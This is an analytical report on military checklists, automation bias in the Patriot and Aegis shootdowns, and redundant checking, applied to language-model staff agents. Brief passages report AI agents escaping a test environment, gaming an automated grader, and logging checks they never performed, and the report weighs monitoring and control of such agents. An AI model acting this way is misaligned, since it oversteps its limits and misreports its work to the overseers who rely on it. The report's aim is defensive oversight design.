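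Minot counts against A2, the premise that armed forces have the checks, at least if A2 means that they carry them out. The checks were written down, the items were observable, and nuclear weapons are about as strong a reason for care as a force can have. A defender of A2 can fairly say that nobody investigates the many moves in which the checks worked, and that the check did work at Barksdale. These points show that the checklist was good, but the lapses at Minot were routine enough that crews no longer saw them as lapses.

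### Agents as followers of procedure

Familiarity and the wish to save time explain much of what happened at Minot. An agent doesn't get bored and can go through the hundredth missile record as thoroughly as the first. That is a good reason to give agents procedural work, but they may still skip steps.

Built-in standard operating procedures did not make MetaGPT's agents reliable, and occasional slips add up over a long procedure. If an agent carried out each step correctly 99% of the time and its slips were independent, it would complete a 50-step procedure without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

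Pressure to reach a goal is another problem. The crews at Minot cut corners to finish sooner. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment when they were stuck. A staff agent could face similar pressure if it had to deliver a complete order by six o'clock and the engineers' report had not arrived. The safe response is to leave the bridge limit blank and tell someone. But if the agent treats a complete order as the goal, it may take a figure from an old map or make one up. Richard and colleagues doubt that test results carry over to the field, partly because an agent's objectives may shift under operational pressure.

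A unit can measure some of this before it relies on an agent. It could give the agent the same procedure many times with an error planted in the material, such as an armed pylon on a list of safe ones, and count how often the agent reports the error. Richard and colleagues think testers could support a narrow claim about how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, if the methods mature. Even if an agent found the planted error in all of 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also goes out of date if the agent keeps a memory of past work, because it then differs slightly from the agent the unit tested.

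An agent's actions would be easier to reconstruct than those of the crews at Minot, because its log would show which records it opened and in what order. Raaberg had to rely on witnesses who contradicted one another, and some refused to give a statement. The log is useful only if someone reads the recorded actions and not just the agent's account of them, since an agent can write that it has confirmed a figure without opening the source.

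### Software that enforces the step

Software can make it impossible to skip a step, and supporters of automation can fairly cite this in reply to the evidence from Minot. Aviation has gone some way towards it. Boeing's electronic checklist takes pilots through the items in order and connects some of them to sensors, so that pilots can't move on until the aircraft is in the right condition. Boorman (2001), writing for Boeing, which has an interest in a favourable comparison, lists errors that crews make with paper and how the electronic version deals with them. For example, pilots may forget a step postponed until later in the flight, so the software adds it to the checklist for the approach or landing. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, a literature review that was not peer reviewed, also finds some improvement, along with new kinds of error.

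At Minot, the munitions control centre already had a tracking program with the correct status of the armed pylon, and the controller could have looked it up before giving permission for the move. If the program had blocked the move automatically, the pylon would have stayed in its shelter whatever the handling team did. This is probably the strongest case for enforcement, because the correct information was available and only human habit kept it from being used.

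Which record the program used would have mattered a great deal. The wing's approved schedule listed the armed pylon for transport, so software that compared the tow team's request with the schedule would have allowed the move. Staff would then have had approval from both the computer and the whiteboard, and the maintenance supervisor's objection might have sounded even less convincing.

Limits on an agent have to be enforced from outside it, as Lemkin's experience with Replit showed. Richard and colleagues call such limits executable constraints and count them among the safeguards that could support a narrow claim about safety once the methods mature. A headquarters could use software that holds back an order until every annex is present and every unit name matches the official list. It could also give the agent no way to send orders. Both limits would work however busy the headquarters was.

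But software can only test conditions that appear in its data. It can confirm that the plan gives a source for the bridge limit, but not that the bridge is still standing. An agent can also meet a requirement without serving its purpose. OpenAI's automatic grader gave a high score to a copied software package, and a form that won't accept an empty field may encourage an agent to invent a figure. Requiring a source therefore helps only if a person sometimes opens it.

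Enforcement also differs from the automation in the engine-fire experiment, although the two can look alike on a screen. A system that holds the order until an officer enters the limit from the engineers' report makes the officer look at the report, whereas one that finds the limit itself and marks the item complete gives the officer a reason not to. A unit under pressure is likely to prefer the automated system because it will be faster and may be more accurate on most days.

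After Minot, the Defense Science Board recommended a return to serial-number checks with a signature at every handover. It also recommended that the Air Force stop keeping nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in the same building. Separation depends less on anyone's attention on the day, because a team can't collect a warhead by mistake from a building that has none, though someone still has to put the missiles in the right building. A staff could apply much the same approach to the fuel trucks by giving the planning agent the engineers' current bridge data and removing its access to the old map.

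## Drills and operating doctrine: the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems

A drill is a response that people practise until they carry it out quickly and without deliberation. Everyone in the crew does the same things in the same order, so each person can rely on the others without asking. But drilling also removes the pause in which someone might ask whether the drill suits the situation.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that the US Army had trained the crews of its Patriot air-defence system in much the same way to pack up missile launchers for a move and to decide whether a radar contact was an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Drills suit packing up launchers, because the job hardly varies and practice makes it faster, but they are poorly suited to identifying radar contacts, because the information that sets off the response may be wrong.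 John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

### Similar modes, different doctrine

The Army's Patriot protects ground forces and bases, and the Navy's Aegis protects ships. Both follow aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Each radar contact a system follows is called a track, and the crew can choose how much of the work on it to leave to the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and Navy use the two systems.

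| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The software identifies the track | Automatic identification mode | Separate settings for querying an aircraft, assigning an identity and removing false tracks |
| The software picks out threats and a person fires | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| The software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |

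Both systems can query an aircraft by radio and check for a coded reply, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). They also use the aircraft's speed, position and electronic emissions to identify it.

The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Two people in a van made a Patriot battery's engagement decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work to identify a track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured people's.

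The contrast is weaker than that. Part of the evidence for the Navy's caution is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, so the Navy may have written it with that accident in mind. The manual says that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact does not send the correct reply. It instructs them to drill until their actions are "almost second nature".

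### How Patriot crews came to trust the software

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode that it later came to prefer. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the software could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough for use against ordinary aircraft.

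The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view. Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. After the war, the Army was pleased with Patriot and, in Hawley's account, complacent about the automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on it but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. Over the following years, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

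Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

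Hawley had predicted trouble, so he has a reason to see later events as proving him right. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which heard from the Army, the Air Force and the manufacturers, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

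The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot crews had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against such a missile, so the launch was within the rules. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot displays its conclusions as icons on a screen, so the crew mostly sees the software's interpretation. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since Hawley says the batteries in the F-18 incident were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

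After a Patriot shot down a Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had units leave the system in automatic but keep the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible launch. Because the batteries were still in automatic, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the target and found an F-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain it had engaged an aircraft.

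The commanders had added a human check, but they had also changed the effect of a familiar order, "bring your launchers to ready". With the software in automatic and a threat on the screen, it amounted to an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

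Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter bombed the Patriot's radar.

The Defense Science Board often could not establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share information well, so a battery might have to judge what it saw almost alone. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the invasion involved nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights.

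These numbers help explain why the crews' trust seemed reasonable. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so an operator could watch friendly aircraft pass for weeks without seeing a dangerous mistake. But two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare, software that classifies nearly every track correctly can still be wrong about a substantial share of the tracks it labels as threats. Operators see mostly ordinary tracks, so their experience gives them little basis for judging how far to trust an alarm.

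The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the ballistic missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A slower, more sceptical crew might not have shot down the Tornado, but it might also have failed to stop a real missile.

After the F-18 incident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission could take longer than a missile's flight, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that would have tested the rule.

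### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The airliner flew towards the ship on its way to Dubai and did not answer repeated radio warnings. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the aircraft. He shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections.

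The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He describes two mistakes related to how the crew used its equipment.

The first concerned IFF. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor saw a reply in a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had aimed the IFF query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand, so the equipment may have picked up a reply from another aircraft near the airfield. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre challenged the identification.

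The second concerned altitude. The reports to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, the sailor reporting its altitude, said it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The airliner was climbing, and the data Aegis had collected were accurate. Three other members of the watch supported the false report, although Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. About 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

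Crowe's review found that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that the sensors gave no clear information that this one was not an F-14. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. Aegis did have the correct altitude, but that did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Crowe also recommended studying whether the ship's large display could show that a contact was "ascending" or "descending", which suggests the crew had to work out the direction from changing numbers during a gunfight.

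The Vincennes is therefore hard to treat as a simple case of people distrusting a machine. Nothing suggests that the crew considered the altitude data and rejected them. The sailor seems to have trusted an IFF reply without establishing which aircraft had sent it. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack, since Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend. Once someone had said "F-14", a report that the aircraft was diving would have fitted what the crew already feared.

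Crowe defended the captain and thought that the altitude mistake probably did not decide the outcome, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. He was not a detached reviewer. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

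### What the comparison can support

The best evidence that doctrine changes how people rely on automation comes from comparing the Army's own practice over time. Patriot had an automatic mode in both 1984 and 2003. The Army at first advised against using it, but later made it the default and trained crews to trust it, and crews then relied on it more. The comparison is imperfect because Patriot's main task had also changed from shooting down aircraft to stopping ballistic missiles, and its software had changed several times.

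The comparison between the Army and the Navy is weaker. The accidents happened 15 years apart, the Navy was defending a ship while the Army was defending troops on land, and the crews faced different threats. Researchers picked these cases because something went wrong. To judge which doctrine is safer, they would need to know how often each kind of crew correctly fired or held fire, and the published accounts do not give comparable figures. The Navy's single accident killed far more people than the Army's two shootdowns, mainly because the target was an airliner.

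*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. Both this explanation and Hawley's can be true, since developers left known classification errors in Patriot and the Army's training encouraged crews to act on them. But if the software was the larger cause, better drills would have prevented less than Hawley's account implies.

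In 2006 the Army tested a new command post for Patriot battalions, similar in concept to the combat centre on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. However, the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance, so the test provides little evidence of what the command post could do with well-trained crews. It does suggest that moving the decision to a larger team is not enough if the training stays the same.

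### Applying this to staff agents

None of this research is about agents built on language models, so applying it to a headquarters requires some inference, but the Patriot modes have rough equivalents there. An agent could collect documents while an officer writes the fuel estimate, draft the estimate for the officer to approve, or send a supply request unless someone stops it.

But an agent may move between these roles during one task. Suppose an officer asks an agent to draft the truck movements. To complete the draft, the agent messages the engineers' agent, which reserves the bridge. The officer thinks everything is still a draft, but another section has already changed its plan. In 2003, the tactical director lost track of the mode even though a crew could read it from a setting. An officer supervising several agents would have more to keep track of, unless the unit uses software permissions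 to fix what each agent can do.

Even when a system's operating mode is clear, it does not show how much a person actually decides. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which presents options to commanders, resembles the semiautomatic mode, but Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Whether that applies to Agent Network depends on what its users know and how often they reject an option.

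Agents' errors may also be harder to train for. After 2003, the Army added situations like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It could do this because some of the errors had recognisable patterns. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. An agent can read the same bridge report correctly one day and wrongly the next, and a new version of the model may make different mistakes. Officers who have memorised last year's errors could miss new ones, so training would have to teach a more general habit, such as asking where a figure came from.

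Unlike a Patriot crew, a brigade staff usually has hours to telephone the engineers. The Army made automatic mode the default mainly because crews lacked time, and that reason is weak for most staff work. It becomes stronger if commanders use agents to shorten planning until nobody has time to call. In his review, Crowe accepted that a crew in combat cannot double-check everything, but wanted a senior officer to confirm reports that change the picture just before firing. A staff that is short of time could do the same with any figure that an agent changes shortly before the commander approves the plan.

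Hawley also recommends building trust gradually and separately for each kind of situation. Army Cyber Command's task-by-task review of human checks fits that advice, provided that the command does not relax checks on one task because an agent succeeded at another. Patriot's record against Scuds was poor evidence that it could recognise a Tornado. Similarly, a run of correct fuel estimates is weak evidence that the agent is right when it recommends abandoning the bridge.

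Drills are still useful for stopping an agent. A unit can practise cutting off the agent's access, saving its log and warning every section that has used its work, because those steps are much the same whatever caused the problem. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is similar. Approving an agent's drafts is poorly suited to drills, because staff who practise approving quickly will learn to do so whether or not the draft is right.

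## Second checkers: when redundancy reduces missed errors

A headquarters can ask a second officer to read a draft because the first may approve a wrong one out of habit. This is a form of redundancy, in which more than one person or system does the same check so that one can catch what another misses. Its value depends on whether the checks are independent, meaning that the second officer is as likely to catch an error the first officer missed as one the first officer caught.

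### The arithmetic of two checks

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* uses an example from Jonathan Bendor's work on redundancy in government. A car has two brake circuits, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a hundred. With a third independent circuit, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand.

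Two officers who read the same fuel estimate are less separate than two brake circuits. Suppose each of them misses a share q of the errors, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, such as an outdated map that both officers trust. Then the share of errors that both miss is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term, βq, is the share of errors that both officers miss because of the common cause. Each officer misses a further share, (1 − β)q, for separate reasons such as tiredness or a skipped line. Those misses coincide only by chance, so we multiply the two shares, which gives the squared term.

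The table shows the results when each checker misses 10% of errors.

| β | Missed because of the common cause | Missed by both through chance | Total for two checkers | Total for three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 0.04% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The formula is approximate because separate misses only matter for errors that the common cause has not already hidden. Correcting for this changes the two-checker totals by less than 0.02 percentage points. The formula also treats all errors as equally hard to find, which is a larger simplification. Some errors are hard for everyone to find, so two officers will tend to miss the same ones even if they share no source. In practice, β has to include that effect too.

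Extra checkers can't bring the share of missed errors below βq. At β = 0.3, adding a third officer lowers that share from 3.5% to 3.0%. Keeping two officers and halving β lowers it to about 2.2%. So the brigade would gain more by giving its second officer the engineers' report than by finding a third officer to read the draft.

### Two people watching one automated system

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simple flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They had to keep the aircraft on a moving target, press a button at certain points on a map and watch a set of gauges. A software aid signaled when to act.

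The students had six chances to make an omission error, when the aid failed to announce an event, and six to make a commission error, when it gave a wrong instruction. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure. If the two members of a pair had missed events independently at about that rate, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

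The researchers also varied the training. They told one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. They taught a third group what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The third group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.31 for students told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors.

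A related experiment in the same report helps explain why the second person added so little. Eighty students did the same tasks, half of them without the aid. Of the six events that the aid did not announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. The events were evidently easy to see, but people with the aid were less watchful for them. If both members of a pair rely on the same alert, they are more likely to miss the same event when the alert does not come, and the aid can then be a common cause of their errors.

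The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The experiment with pairs has some weaknesses as a guide to a headquarters. The second student had 75 multiplication problems to do and left the button-pressing to the first, so the checker was distracted, as a section chief with other work may be. The participants were students, although Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among pilots in two-person crews in a NASA simulation. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. With 48 crews of each kind, the student experiment could have missed a small benefit.

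People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested this in two experiments. Participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some worked alone, some had a partner and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated, and some had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance.

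Participants who expected only a team evaluation made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. When Cymek combined the partners' results, they were no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

Loafing can remove most of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of the failures, and loafing reduces that by 25%, so each partner finds 60%. If their misses were independent, the two would find 84% between them, only four percentage points more than one person working alone. At full effort, they would find 96%. The loss comes from a higher q, so it would occur even if β were zero.

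The captains of the 101st Airborne wanted a named validator for each class of staff product. Naming one person avoids the worst of the loafing, but Cymek's participants improved because they expected to hear how they had done, and signing a product doesn't give a validator that feedback. In a headquarters, staff may not discover an error in an estimate until weeks later, if ever. A unit could plant known errors in some drafts, tell each validator privately which ones they missed, and remove the errors before the drafts go any further. If it appoints two validators for one product, it should record their findings separately. Validators who only sign jointly would be in much the same position as the partners who loafed.

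Skitka's results suggest that showing validators examples of the agent's past mistakes may work better than telling them to verify everything, which achieved little. The examples would probably help most with catching wrong statements in a draft estimate. To catch omissions, validators could list what the estimate should contain before opening it, though neither experiment tested this.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, sees the same problem in the Minot incident. In *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, he writes that nobody checked the missiles' type because everyone assumed someone else would. Raaberg's findings partly support him, since some tow drivers relied on a colleague's check. But the controller failed to look up the pylon because of a lack of training, which would have happened even if the procedure had only one check.

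Checkers in a staff also talk to each other. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Some decided alone, and others discussed each case in a group chat until they agreed. All saw the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm several US states have used for this purpose. Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they were not significantly more accurate. In the chats, groups sometimes used its prediction as a starting point or to settle a disagreement.

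Everyone in those groups had the same information about the defendant, much like several officers reviewing one agent's draft. This suggests that the officers should each write down their objections before discussing the draft. The comparison is weaker for the mission analysis briefing, where the engineers bring a report that the logistics officer has not seen.

### Agents that check other agents

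Having a partner will not make a second agent check less carefully, and an agent costs far less than a second officer, so a unit could easily have five agents review every draft. The gain would depend mostly on β, and researchers have now measured how often language models make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

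These percentages show how often a mistake would look like confirmation, but they are not values of β because they do not show how often both models are wrong. If two agents give different weight limits for the bridge, the staff can see that at least one is wrong and ask the engineers, but they have no reason to ask if both agents give the same wrong limit.

Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder for another good model to catch. Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A headquarters that has an old, cheap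 model review a new one's drafts can expect such false alarms.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found a similar problem with automated scorers. For 16 of 19 scorers, wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed a fixed threshold more often when they came from a large Llama model than from a small one. Adjusting the threshold for each model removed the difference, but a check that can only pass or fail an answer has no threshold to adjust. A unit that upgrades its drafting agent should therefore retest its checks, even if the new agent makes fewer errors overall.

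Forecasting is somewhat closer to staff work than answering multiple-choice questions is, since an intelligence section has to judge what the enemy will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those studies used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that agreement among three models about the enemy's next move is much weaker evidence than agreement among three analysts.

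A common way to combine models is to take a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

The same results suggest that the extra models would be better used to flag answers for a person to check. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. If a person checked every question on which the models disagreed, very few errors would go unnoticed. But with 15 models, at least one will often disagree, so staff would face many interruptions. A unit might use only two or three models to reduce the interruptions and accept that it will miss more errors.

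Running copies of one agent with the same instructions is the cheapest arrangement and probably the least useful. *VStress* (2026) simulated a majority vote of five checks. When the checks were independent, the vote was 11 percentage points more accurate than a single check. When errors came partly from a shared prompt, the gain fell to 5 points. In the worst case, where the errors were deliberately made to coincide, five checks were slightly less accurate than one.

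### Whether mixing vendors helps

A unit could use GenAI.mil to have one company's model check another's. Research from 2026 suggests this helps somewhat, mainly because the models differ and less because they come from different companies.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Switching one agent to a different model made their failures significantly less correlated. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

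If two copies fail equally often, the 90% figure means that when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. Adding a second checker like that would reduce a 10% miss rate only to about 9.5%. However, the second agent in these tasks worked from what the first one passed on, so some of the joint failures may come from the handover rather than shared blind spots. The study is a preprint by independent researchers, and finding no vendor effect in one set of tests does not prove there is none.

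Other work finds that models from different companies fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six labs on 41 difficult questions and found an average error correlation of 0.43. If two checkers each missed 10% of errors, with that correlation, almost 5% of errors would get past both. This is only a rough indication, because the paper describes the size of the correlation as unstable and draws no conclusion about how well a mixed panel would perform.

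Mixed panels bring some benefit. The review *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models made them less likely to fail together, but the gain in reliability was less than half of what it would be if the models failed independently, and it depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. According to the review, vendor labels are weak evidence of independence, since companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models.

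A unit can test whether two models complement each other by giving both the same old drafts with known errors and counting the errors that both miss. Planners who skip this test and assume that the models miss errors independently will be too optimistic. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, that assumption overstated the gain from mixing two models by up to about 7 percentage points.

Changing the checking method may help more than changing which company supplies the checking model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a structured method for verifying arguments with two automated judges that assess an answer as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. Fifteen problems is a small number, and the overlap was probably still larger than independent checkers would produce, but the result is better than those of most studies of models that all use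 the same method.

For the bridge, a different method could be as simple as a short program that compares the weight of the heaviest loaded truck with the limit in the engineers' database. The program doesn't use a language model, so it wouldn't share the blind spots of the drafting agent's model.

Changing the method or the model would not help if every checker used the outdated map. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about software, noting that a panel of any size still judges a program against a specification it did not write and cannot question. The second agent should therefore start from different material. A staff could give it the engineers' report and the list of trucks, ask whether the trucks can cross, and only then compare its answer with the draft. If the agent sees the draft first, it is more likely to check the wording rather than the conclusion.

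When the added checkers are agents reading the same draft, these results give a good deal of support to B4, the premise that adding checkers does not repair the loss. The support is much weaker when a checker has its own source or method. In that case, the main obstacle is setting up the second check and keeping its data current.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding backup people or parts can do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

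An extra component can itself cause the system to fail. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines as well, for example by starting a fire. Suppose the aircraft can fly on any one engine and failures are rare. A second engine then lowers the risk of a crash by about a fifth, but a third raises it to about a fifth above the risk with one engine, because one more engine could destroy the others. According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777. At a nuclear site, a guard who secretly helps attackers is the equivalent of the engine fire, and each added guard raises the chance of having hired one.

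A reviewing agent that can edit the draft could do similar damage by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one. It could also pass bad instructions to other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent had doubts about going further until another wrote "GO". A unit can avoid much of this risk by having reviewing agents write comments for a person to read, without letting them edit the draft or message the agents that wrote it.

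Sagan also expects guards to shirk when they believe that others will do the work, much as Cymek's participants did. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) applies this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because its switches were upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. We can't tell from this case whether he is right, because a smaller group might have missed it too.

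The remaining danger is that people take more risks because they feel protected. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in the booster rockets. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second seal sat behind the first. The cold affected both seals. Sagan's explanation is disputed, and other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules about what counted as evidence.

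This might be less noticeable in a headquarters. A planner who knows that two agents and a validator will read the draft may not check the date on the map. A commander may cut the planning time for the same reason.

### Replies to Sagan, and the aircraft carriers

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another's performance but shows that Sagan's result depends heavily on his numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of what remains. The force then reaches a higher peak effectiveness than in Sagan's version, and although it eventually declines, it never collapses. If the reduction is only 5%, a large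 enough force is almost 100% effective.

Nobody had published data on which version is closer to the truth. Bunn adds that a larger force can do things a small one can't, such as never leaving one guard alone where a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. He also partly supports Sagan, noting that sites that add guards in a hurry may overwork the ones they have or hire people with less training. A brigade that names more validators without giving them more time would have the same problem.

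Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three dangers on a computer. Infiltration by insiders was enough to make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overconfidence did no damage by itself but left the site more exposed to an insider. Because the model builds in Sagan's assumptions, it can show that his argument is coherent but not how large the effects are. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thinks Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls.

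Aircraft carriers are the best-known military example in favor of redundancy. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations at sea, where crews launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents. The researchers had expected strict hierarchy and were surprised by how flexible the crews were day to day. They also describe extensive overlapping checks. Nearly everyone who helps bring an aircraft aboard takes part in constant communication over several channels and listens for anything that does not fit. Even a junior sailor on the deck can halt operations if they see a danger.

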